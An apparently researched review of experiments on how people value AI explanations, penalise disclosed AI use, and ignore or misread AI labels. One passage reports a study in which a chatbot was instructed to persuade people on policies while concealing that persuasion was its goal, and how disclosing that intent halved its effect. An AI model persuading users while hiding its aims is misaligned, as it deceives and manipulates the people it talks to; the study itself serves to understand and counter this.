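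These participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact about race and gender, rather than simply seeing no profit in reading the explanation. Chan calls this wilful ignorance. To test it, Chan replaced the two borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their telephone numbers were odd or even. This explanation took no less effort to read and was just as useless to an officer who cared only about the bonus, yet the difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished. The difference also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial.

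When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem reports a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the shift.

Other participants judged the officers and could spend a little of their own money to cut an officer's bonus. On average, they took 13.3% of earnings from officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias, so the judges did not excuse ignorance the officer could have avoided.

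Wilful ignorance is undervaluing in the social sense. The officer foresees well enough how the explanation might affect her bonus or her conscience, but the borrower is harmed when she doesn't look. Whether she also falls short of her own standards depends on what she would have said about fair lending beforehand. But wilful ignorance explains only a small part of the result. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the pay scheme changed that share by about nine percentage points. Most of those who skipped it would probably have done so on a fixed bonus too.

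### Missing what an explanation is for

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants predicted whether a real past applicant had repaid a loan, and could earn a bonus for being right. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. Chan used a standard method for eliciting honest bids, in which the price is random and anyone who bids at least that price pays it instead of their own bid. Participants therefore gain nothing by bidding less than the explanation is worth to them.

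After the first bid, participants learned for free that the applicant had spent a two-year employment gap on an accredited training course. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. As in the invented example, this information made the explanation more useful, because a participant who knew that the gap lay behind the label could now discount the label. When participants bid again, their bids fell by 25.6%. Bids rose only among participants who had worked through the reasoning in a short tutorial, and the increase was 23.7%.

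Perhaps the participants without the tutorial thought they had already learned what they needed from the news. They knew the gap was harmless, but not whether the gap or something else had caused the AI's objection. Chan describes this as a failure to reason contingently, which means thinking through what one would do in each possible case.

The free information always came second, so part of the fall may reflect fading curiosity. Fading curiosity can't explain why bids rose in the tutorial group, which went through the same sequence. The tutorial might have hinted that a higher bid was the right answer, but the design allows a check. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned for half of the 1,000 participants to see any explanation they bought only after their prediction was final. The explanation could not help them predict, so any increase in their bids would have to come from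 something other than its usefulness.

This is the best evidence so far that people undervalue explanations in the second sense, by passing up information that would improve their own decisions. The line became more useful but took no more effort to read, so the rival hypothesis predicts higher bids.

The percentages show that bids moved in the wrong direction, but not that they ended up too low. Suppose someone in the invented example first bids 0.40 out of curiosity for an explanation that can't affect her decision. After the news she cuts her bid by 25.6%, to about 0.30, which is still more than the 0.25 the explanation is now worth to her in making the decision. Beretta and Rinzivillo expect some people to undervalue explanations and others to overvalue them. People who trust a system too much see no reason to look at its explanations, while people who overestimate their control may keep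 asking why a forecast is bad when they can do nothing about it.

### From loan officers to borrowers

Chan's participants were members of the public playing the part of the bank. In the first experiment, their interests were close to the opposite of a borrower's. An officer with a stake in repayment could lose money by acting on evidence of discrimination, whereas a refused borrower could use the same evidence to challenge the decision. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that borrowers avoid explanations. It does give a reason to doubt that a bank's staff will look for bias voluntarily, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires the bank to explain. Professional loan officers might behave differently from online participants because they have more money at stake, more training and a legal department.

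The second experiment is more relevant to borrowers, who usually know things about themselves that the model does not. For the Vienna applicant, remembering that she repaid her debt and learning that the model counted the debt are complements. If applicants reason like Chan's participants, some will skip an explanation because they already know their finances are in order, even though that knowledge is what would make the explanation useful. Chan did not test this on applicants, and both findings come from a single working paper, so they need replication, ideally with people whose own loans are at stake.

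An older experiment seems to contradict the low demand that Chan found. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) measured what people would pay for investment advice from an algorithm. Participants offered more when the advice came with a general account of how the algorithm worked or a record of its performance. The increase was only marginally significant when the advice came with the features behind the recommendation, which is closer to what the loan applicant would get. But participants were paying for the advice and the explanation together, so they may have taken the explanation as a sign of a better product and would not necessarily have paid for it separately.

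### Saving attention

People also skip explanations because they are satisfied with the answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked paid online participants to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, though the researchers had assumed that everyone would read it. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation, and 87% of participants missed it.

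Participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one, so they were not simply clicking through. Everyone who saw the hidden instruction already agreed with the AI. Final answers that took less than two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this doesn't mean that reading made their answers worse, but there is no obvious sign that hurrying made them less accurate.

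Reading an explanation less carefully when the AI agrees with you is often sensible by the value-of-information calculation, because the explanation then matters only if it can persuade you that you and the AI are both wrong. Participants abandoned an answer that the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. They might have done so more often had they read the explanations more carefully, so that figure can't prove the explanations were useless. The habit is also risky where a person and a model share a prejudice, because the model's agreement removes the person's reason to look for that prejudice.

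Some hospital staff similarly see less need for explanations in certain uses of AI. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought an explanation was less necessary for assigning a bed than for diagnosing pneumonia, which staff might confuse with another lung disease. A physician in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* was content with little detail because the AI's score was an extra data point for double-checking a clinical assessment. Neither is undervaluing explanations in the second sense if an explanation would not have changed the decision.

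### How often people use explanations outside the laboratory

Few companies publish how often customers open an explanation, and the available figures are hard to interpret. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. A source lets a reader check a summary but does not explain why the system wrote it. Someone who only wanted a shop's opening hours also had little reason to check.

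Advertising platforms such as Facebook have long let users ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement. In *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues cite earlier research in which users did not know about such explanations or ignored them. The researchers followed 60 people for four weeks, asking them about advertisements they had just seen. Participants wanted an explanation for about 30% of 4,251 advertisements, often to confirm or dismiss a suspicion about how a company had obtained their data.

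Even that share may be too high because, according to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), users tend to accept an explanation when they see no downside to it. Those who did want one may have had little to gain from the button on Facebook. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes controlled campaigns in which researchers found that Facebook's ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

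Better usage data alone would not settle the matter. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) found no correlation between how much people used the explanations in a fairness tool and how well they understood it. Some people hovered over the details because they were curious and others because they were confused, and the logs did not show which.

Loan applicants in Poland are the closest real counterpart to the Vienna applicant. Since May 2019, they have been able to ask the bank which factors, including personal data, affected its assessment and whether a human or an algorithm made it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Poland, a law made loan algorithms transparent. Implementation is nonexistent* reports that only two of the ten largest banks gave figures when asked how many requests they had received. PKO Bank Polski, the largest, had received 859, and Credit Agricole 1,025. Polish banks granted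 almost 6.8 million instalment loans between April 2019 and November 2020. A request rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the loans came from all banks and exclude refused applicants, who have the most reason to ask. But even if the two banks had granted only a tenth of those loans, they would have received fewer than three requests per thousand loans.

But the answers were poor. In July 2020 the Polish financial regulator criticised banks for listing general categories of data without saying anything specific about the applicant. AlgorithmWatch's reporter, who had bought a games console on credit, waited three months for a page and a half that named eight general factors, such as household data and source of income. He could not tell whether the bank would have refused him the loan if his salary had been slightly lower. An applicant who expected such a reply had good reason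 not to write, and many others may never have heard of the right. At Credit Agricole, 443 of the requests came in 2020, which suggests they had arrived faster in the law's first eight months. Customers may have learned that the replies were of little use, or publicity about the new law may have faded.

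## Experiments in which AI labels lower trust and acceptance

People can usually choose whether to open an explanation, but they often get a label or statement about AI use without asking for one. When they notice it, they tend to think less of the work and of whoever produced it. To measure this disclosure penalty, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same piece of work, tell only some of them that AI helped make it, and compare the average ratings. Because the work is identical, the difference must come from the disclosure.

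The comparison group may read nothing about who made the work, or may read that a human made it. In the second case, the measured penalty could include a bonus for human authorship. Both designs measure how people respond to the information but can't show whether AI work is usually worse, so a penalty alone doesn't prove prejudice.

### Trust in people who say they used AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and hiring managers. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI for their work. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements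 disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These percentages are differences in average trust, not the share of people who took their business elsewhere.

Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, to say that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the result. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty to disclose would not necessarily protect those who comply. But trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through a detector.

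Handing work to someone else does not fully explain the lower trust. Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, points out that students had less trust in a teacher who graded with AI than in one who left the grading to a human assistant. Participants also had less trust in a person who used AI than in an AI system that did the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion over who did what when a person and a machine share the work.

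In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked why disclosure makes people's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for its setting. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading icon. Average trust in the director was 15% lower with the disclosure (2.38) than without it (2.81). Participants who saw the disclosure also considered his way of working less typical, and considered him less committed to his job and less authentic.

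Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice that using AI is unusual, then question the user's commitment and sincerity, and finally trust the user less. The data fit this sequence but do not establish it, because the researchers measured these impressions without varying them independently. Someone who disliked the director for using ChatGPT might have rated him lower on every question.

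The researchers also asked 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Only 76 had any concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Their answers matched the three proposed causes, but the questions had prompted those answers. One question defined moral legitimacy partly as being sincere, so it is not surprising that people wrote about sincerity.

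### Poems and stories

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Each participant read a poem or story and learned that its writer was an AI model, a human or, in some experiments, a human using AI. Disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

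The researchers tried repeatedly to shrink the penalty, as their *Online Appendix* describes. They varied the narrator's perspective, compared poetry with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge a text's coherence instead of its artistry, and first showed others an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased it in one experiment, but two further experiments did not reproduce that result.

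Presenting the work as a collaboration did not help either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people each read one of five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably all written without AI. Readers who believed an AI had written the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than those who believed a human had. The drop was 0.390 points for readers who believed a human had written it using an AI model. Poor AI writing therefore can't account for the lower ratings.

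It is less clear whether the penalty changes what people buy. In one experiment, 864 participants could give up a $0.10 bonus to read another text, and the AI label did not significantly affect their choice. But the label alone did not significantly reduce the text's appeal here either, so the result does not show that people ignore a penalty once money is at stake.

### News and advertising

Participants in the experiments on creative writing were recruited through online platforms and may not resemble the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, recruited by a survey company through randomly selected addresses. In mid-2024 the participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with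 an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale, or 3.2% of the range. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

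Trials with working newsrooms also found mixed and mostly small effects. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a survey of readers who saw disclosures in real stories from ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Of these readers, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. They had chosen to answer a survey about AI, so many probably had strong opinions.

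In a controlled experiment with 3,995 people, Trusting News found that disclosing the use of AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents slightly reduced trust in the news organisation. The drop from disclosing the use of AI to write a first draft was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 2,008 people, the drop from disclosing AI summaries was not significant either, and disclosing AI translation made almost no difference.

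The evidence on how much detail a disclosure should give is contradictory. In the first of these experiments, people had more confidence in the organisation when it also disclosed how and why it had used AI and that a human had reviewed the work. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a one-line disclosure did not measurably lower trust, but a detailed one lowered trust in lifestyle articles, though not in political ones. Half the participants said they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet after reading articles without disclosures, compared with 44% after one-line disclosures and 28% after detailed ones.

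The finding in favour of detail deserves more weight because it comes from a far larger experiment. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people and excluded six who had not noticed or read a disclosure, which left groups of 16 and 18 for comparing brief and detailed disclosures. Their participants also read the articles without disclosures first, so any loss of interest over the hour would have made both kinds of disclosure look worse.

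Even so, 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed version. Readers may want information that makes them trust an outlet less, and they may be right to want it. When an article carried a disclosure, participants also more often used tokens, which they believed were limited, to see its source. In interviews, they attributed this to curiosity about the topic more often than to distrust.

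In advertising, the penalty appears in behaviour as well as ratings. Patil and Rice (2026) analysed eight studies that combined data from Meta with experiments. MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. That drop would halve a rate of about 4.5% but cut a rate of 20% by only a ninth. Viewers inferred that the advertiser had made little effort and that the product was low quality. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines.

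Other advertising research suggests that wording matters. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, found that labels implying more automation did more damage to perceived authenticity and attitudes towards the advertisement. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* found that viewers liked an advertisement more when they considered the disclosure of AI's role transparent, especially if the disclosure came with a sign of regulatory compliance. These results help advertisers decide how to disclose AI use but do not show that disclosing it is better for business than saying nothing.

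### When concealment pays

Someone who discloses AI use accepts a certain loss to avoid the risk of a larger one. Let *d* be the cost of disclosing, *e* the cost of being exposed by someone else, and *q* the probability of exposure. A person who conceals loses *q* × *e* on average, so concealment pays whenever

q × e < d, or equivalently q < d / e.

If exposure costs twice as much as disclosure, concealment costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a freelance designer would lose €200 of future work by telling a client she used AI, and €400 if the client found out some other way. If the chance of discovery is 10%, concealment costs her an average of €40, which is €160 less than disclosure.

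In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI use may be the better policy because being exposed erodes trust even more. For a purely self-interested person, this holds only if exposure is likely enough, and many people doubt that it is. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which examined disclosure in academic writing, often described disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify the statements. One participant would mention AI "only […] if it was substantial".

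Concealment makes less sense in a long relationship. Suppose the designer works for the same client repeatedly, with a 5% chance of discovery on each project. If one honest conversation would settle the matter for good, she incurs *d* only once by disclosing. If she conceals, the chance that the client has found out passes 50% after 14 projects, and her expected loss then exceeds *d* even if *e* is only twice *d*.

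If disclosure is voluntary, the people who disclose will mostly be those who feel obliged to, expect to be caught, or have an audience that doesn't mind. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said their willingness to disclose depended on the audience and the stakes, and in some situations people told colleagues but not clients. People will therefore tend not to disclose AI use when their audience would object most, which is often when the audience most wants to know.

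The standard economic argument that silence about AI use should not last depends on honest claims being easy to make and verify. Under those conditions, people who did not use AI would say so, and readers would infer that everyone else did. But a claim to have worked without AI is hard to verify and may not bring any benefit. In the Trusting News experiment, confidence was highest both when there was no label and when a label said that the organisation had not used AI. Journalists who write their own stories gain little by saying so if readers already assume it.

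Concealing AI use also harms writers who don't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people who believe that human and AI texts are mixed together distrust writing they suspect is AI-generated. On Amazon, this suspicion can fall on any book whose origin readers can't verify. Disclosure can reduce the suspicion. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes research in which readers speculated about the origin of scientific abstracts that had no disclosure, while adding a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust.

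A mandate changes the calculation only if it makes exposure more likely, increases the loss from exposure, or reduces the loss from disclosure. At a 5% chance of exposure, the designer would need to face a fine of €3,600 on top of her €400 loss for concealment to cost her as much on average as disclosure, since 5% of €4,000 is €200. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strict enforcement, for instance with AI detectors, although Glessmer calls these questionable. Without enforcement, a mandate puts people who comply at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. Many of the cases in these experiments, such as a routine email or a cover letter, fall outside the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act.

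### Bias or fair inference

Whether the penalty is unfair depends on what people are judging. A reader of the article on universal basic income could not check most of its facts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 12% of AI-written news reports contain a serious error, compared with 8% of those by journalists. Even though the text in the experiment was the same with or without the label, a sensible reader would then trust the labelled article less, because the label is evidence about errors she can't check for herself.

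That reasoning is harder to apply to a story the reader has just finished, because the label adds nothing about the plot or style that the reader hasn't already seen. Participants who rated a prize-winning story lower because they thought AI had written it had not discovered hidden flaws, though they may have enjoyed it less. In every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured how authentic a text seemed, lower perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the lower ratings. Someone who values a poem partly as one person's account of grief loses something real when she learns that nobody felt it. Enjoying the poem less is then a matter of taste, though rating its technical quality lower is harder to defend.

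Judgements of the author differ from judgements of the text, because AI use can be evidence of how much work a person did. In two of the experiments on creative writing, the penalty reversed once the researchers accounted for perceived effort. Among readers who thought equal effort had gone into the text, those who thought AI had written it tended to rate it higher. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which people trusted the quality of labelled and unlabelled text equally but considered creators who had used AI less qualified and less hard-working. Employers and teachers have good reason to care about effort, since it may predict how someone will perform without the tool.

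The advertising results also suggest that viewers were drawing inferences from the use of AI more than expressing general hostility to it. They reacted less favorably when AI use contradicted the appeal of a handmade product than when it suited a company that promotes its efficient machines. The penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments was likewise smaller among people who considered AI accurate. Someone who expects more mistakes from AI has more reason to discount its work, whether or not that expectation is correct.

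Other results look more like bias. Disclosing that AI had only proofread a text still lowered trust, although it gave readers almost no reason to think worse of the author. Schilke and Reimann note in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* that people criticise others for using AI even as they use it themselves. Some readers also gave the label more weight than the evidence supported. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which readers preferred news articles presented as human-written, although computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility when readers did not know the source.

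A reaction can also be reasonable for each person and still do harm. A client who marks down a designer who admits using AI may be drawing a fair conclusion about effort, but she also gives every designer who hears of it a reason to keep quiet, so the next client learns less. People may therefore undervalue disclosure in the social sense, because they use the information but don't reward the honesty that supplied it. A client could avoid this by marking down the use of AI while giving credit for the admission, but in these experiments any such credit was too small to offset the penalty.

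### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Raj and colleagues found no sign that the penalty disappeared between March 2023 and June 2024. AI use has since spread widely, and the evidence on whether this reduces the penalty is mixed. Schilke and Reimann found no reduction among people who were familiar with AI or used it often. In the Trusting News survey, more than 40% of those who used AI at least weekly said a disclosure made them more likely to trust the story, compared with 30% of all respondents. But readers under 35 were more likely than older ones to say they trusted the story much less.

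Hearing that AI use is common may matter more. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues told half their participants about generative AI and its growing use in journalism. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.160 points less in this group, although the researchers had expected the introduction to make the label more damaging. The average drop across both groups was 0.163 points, so it must have been about 0.24 without the introduction and 0.08 with it. The results also imply that most of the change came from higher ratings of the labelled article, and the rest from lower ratings of the unlabelled one. The introduction may have made AI seem more normal, while also making a few readers suspicious of the article without a label.

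The clearest case without a detectable penalty for disclosing AI use comes from software, where AI use is now routine. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) studied professionals who review code, 97.8% of whom also used AI to generate code. They did not detectably penalise authors who disclosed AI use. Gai and colleagues had earlier found a penalty among code reviewers overall, but almost none among the 41% who had adopted AI.

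This result fits Schilke and Reimann's account, in which the loss of trust begins with a sense that using AI is unusual. If everyone in an office uses AI, admitting to it violates no expectation. But programmers can also read and test a colleague's code, so they have less need to guess its quality from how it was produced. Even if AI becomes equally common in grading or journalism, the result may not carry over, because readers there can rarely check the work so directly.

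*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only the papers' statements about AI use. The AI reviewers did not significantly lower their ratings when a statement mentioned AI help with writing, code or research, but they gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done all the work.

If the penalty for disclosing AI use does shrink, disclosure will need less enforcement. Suppose disclosure cost the freelance designer €20 instead of €200, while being found out still cost her €400 because the client would resent the secrecy. She would then be better off disclosing if the chance of discovery were above 5%, even without a fine.

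## Experiments in which AI labels are ignored or misread

A label can lower trust only if people notice it and let it affect their judgement. Often they don't see it, or they see it and think what they would have thought without it. Sometimes they draw an unsupported conclusion, such as that a labelled post is false or an unlabelled one is true. These failures need different remedies. A bigger label helps people who overlooked a small one, but it does nothing for those who already knew they were dealing with AI, and it could make matters worse for those who misread it.

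### Labels that people do not see

Some platforms make AI labels hard to find. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of AI content on TikTok and Instagram, found that Instagram's browser version displayed no AI labels. On Instagram's app, users often had to expand a post's description to see one. TikTok showed its labels in both versions, but some creators disclosed AI use only in a hashtag or description, which was often hidden.

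The size of a label's type also affects how viewers respond to it. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test by American political consultants, in which viewers watched an advertisement for an invented candidate for mayor. One version used no AI, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version also saw the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Many didn't notice it in small type, but in larger type it reduced trust, even in the advertisement made without AI.

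The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants conducted the research. The association's members make such advertisements and have to comply with the disclaimer laws, so the foundation had an interest in finding that disclaimers do harm. The association's director of advocacy used the results to criticise those laws. The disclaimer's wording may also have increased the effect. The consultants chose it as the most generic disclaimer that state laws require, but it mentions manipulation. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that a "Manipulated" label on misleading images reduced belief about twice as much as an "AI-Generated" label. The viewers who distrusted the advertisement made without AI had believed a false disclaimer rather than misread it.

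People may also forget a label or disbelieve it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. Afterwards, participants remembered poorly where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct such mistakes. Participants who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, though, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

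### Labels that people see but that change nothing

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when almost everyone notices the label. In late July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

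The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, but participants were told different things about it. One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which named the policy the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

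| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Memory of the disclosure | 29.5% falsely remembered a label | 97.8% remembered the label | 79.1% remembered the intent disclosure |

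The label alone had no detectable effect on how much people's attitudes shifted, how warmly they felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect on persuasion at 0.06 points, after adjusting for people's initial attitudes and the policy they discussed.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that a label has practically no effect, because a study that is too small will also fail to find a significant difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they set a limit of 3.7 points in either direction, within which they would treat the label as practically equivalent to no label. They then tested whether they could rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more, and also an increase of 3.7 points or more. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 1.23 points.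 The estimate's distances from the lower and upper limits, in standard errors, were therefore

(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.06 and (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 2.96.

Both distances easily exceed the value of about 1.64 needed to rule out the larger effect at the usual 5% level. The limit of 3.7 points was wide, at almost 30% of the shift in the group without a disclosure, but the data support a narrower one. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.97 to 2.08 points, so the label is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about a sixth.

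The most likely explanation is that the label told people nothing new, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had talked to a chatbot. Information people already have can't improve their decisions, so those who gave this label no weight were not undervaluing it. The result may not apply where the machine is harder to recognise, such as when an AI voice agent phones someone who expects a human.

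Labels can fail to reduce persuasion even when people learn something new from them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought the message was AI-generated, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and neither label significantly changed that figure, how accurate people thought the message was, or their willingness to share it.

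Gallegos and colleagues estimated the effect about as precisely, though they did not run an equivalence test. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points. However, their label described the author as an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which may have reassured people as much as the mention of AI worried them. They had also corrected the factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people had firm views.

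Ignoring the author can be reasonable when a message consists of arguments. A good reason for paying student athletes is still good if AI wrote it. But readers have reason to be warier of AI-written factual claims they can't check. The earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this distinction, since the label made an article seem less accurate without detectably changing support for the policy it described.

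Labels on images and videos also tend to change what people think of the content more than what they do with it. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated barely changed people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. In *From AI labels to trust*, people who saw a label on AI videos considered them less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on trust or intention to share.

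Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, although the posts may have differed in other ways. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites two studies in which engagement fell.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

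Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure cut the chatbot's persuasive effect roughly in half. It reduced the shift in attitudes by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, and reduced the estimated shift for all 60 policies compared with no disclosure. People who saw the disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they argued against the chatbot more in their heads. They also disagreed more openly, with 15.5% using a phrase such as "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found the conversation more manipulative, but not significantly more irritating.

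These people had learned something new and useful, because a fact means less if the speaker chose it to win you over, and the chatbot had been instructed to hide that it was doing this. The result supports the rival hypothesis that people discount useless disclosures and respond to more useful ones. It is also evidence against the view that people have stopped reading notices, although the ten-second wait made this notice unusually hard to skip.

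The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked, because participants received the goal, the method and the instruction to conceal the goal together. The instruction may account for much of the effect. "It has been told not to admit this" sounds damning, and a campaign that gave its chatbot no such instruction would have a milder disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to intent disclosures and stop reacting. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas in real life some would leave as soon as they read the card.

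More basically, an intent disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot. The experimenters quoted the real instructions, but a company could publish a harmless summary and keep the real ones secret. It would have a motive, because participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and auditable. An auditor would need access to the instructions themselves, so even a disclosure aimed at the public would depend on institutional disclosure.

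Halving persuasion also does not necessarily improve people's opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that research, 62% of one model's factual claims were accurate under such instructions, compared with 78% under others. Greater resistance protects people from the false claims, but it may also lead them to dismiss true ones. A health agency that used a chatbot to correct myths about vaccines would also lose some influence.

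### Treating a label as a verdict on truth

An AI label describes how a text or picture was made, but many people also take it as a sign of whether the content is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or ChatGPT had written them. Accurate headlines by human journalists therefore lost credibility when they were labeled by mistake.

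Altay and Gilardi traced the reaction to how much work readers assumed AI had done. In their second experiment, the label "AI-generated" had no significant effect on ratings among participants who were told it meant that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. The label lowered ratings among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much among those given no definition. Readers seem to assume by default that AI did all the work. This supports the EU's decision to offer separate icons for fully generated and partly altered content, provided that people understand the difference.

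*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a similar side effect for images in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels correctly made AI images seem less authentic, but they also reduced belief in the accompanying posts' claims, even when those claims were true.

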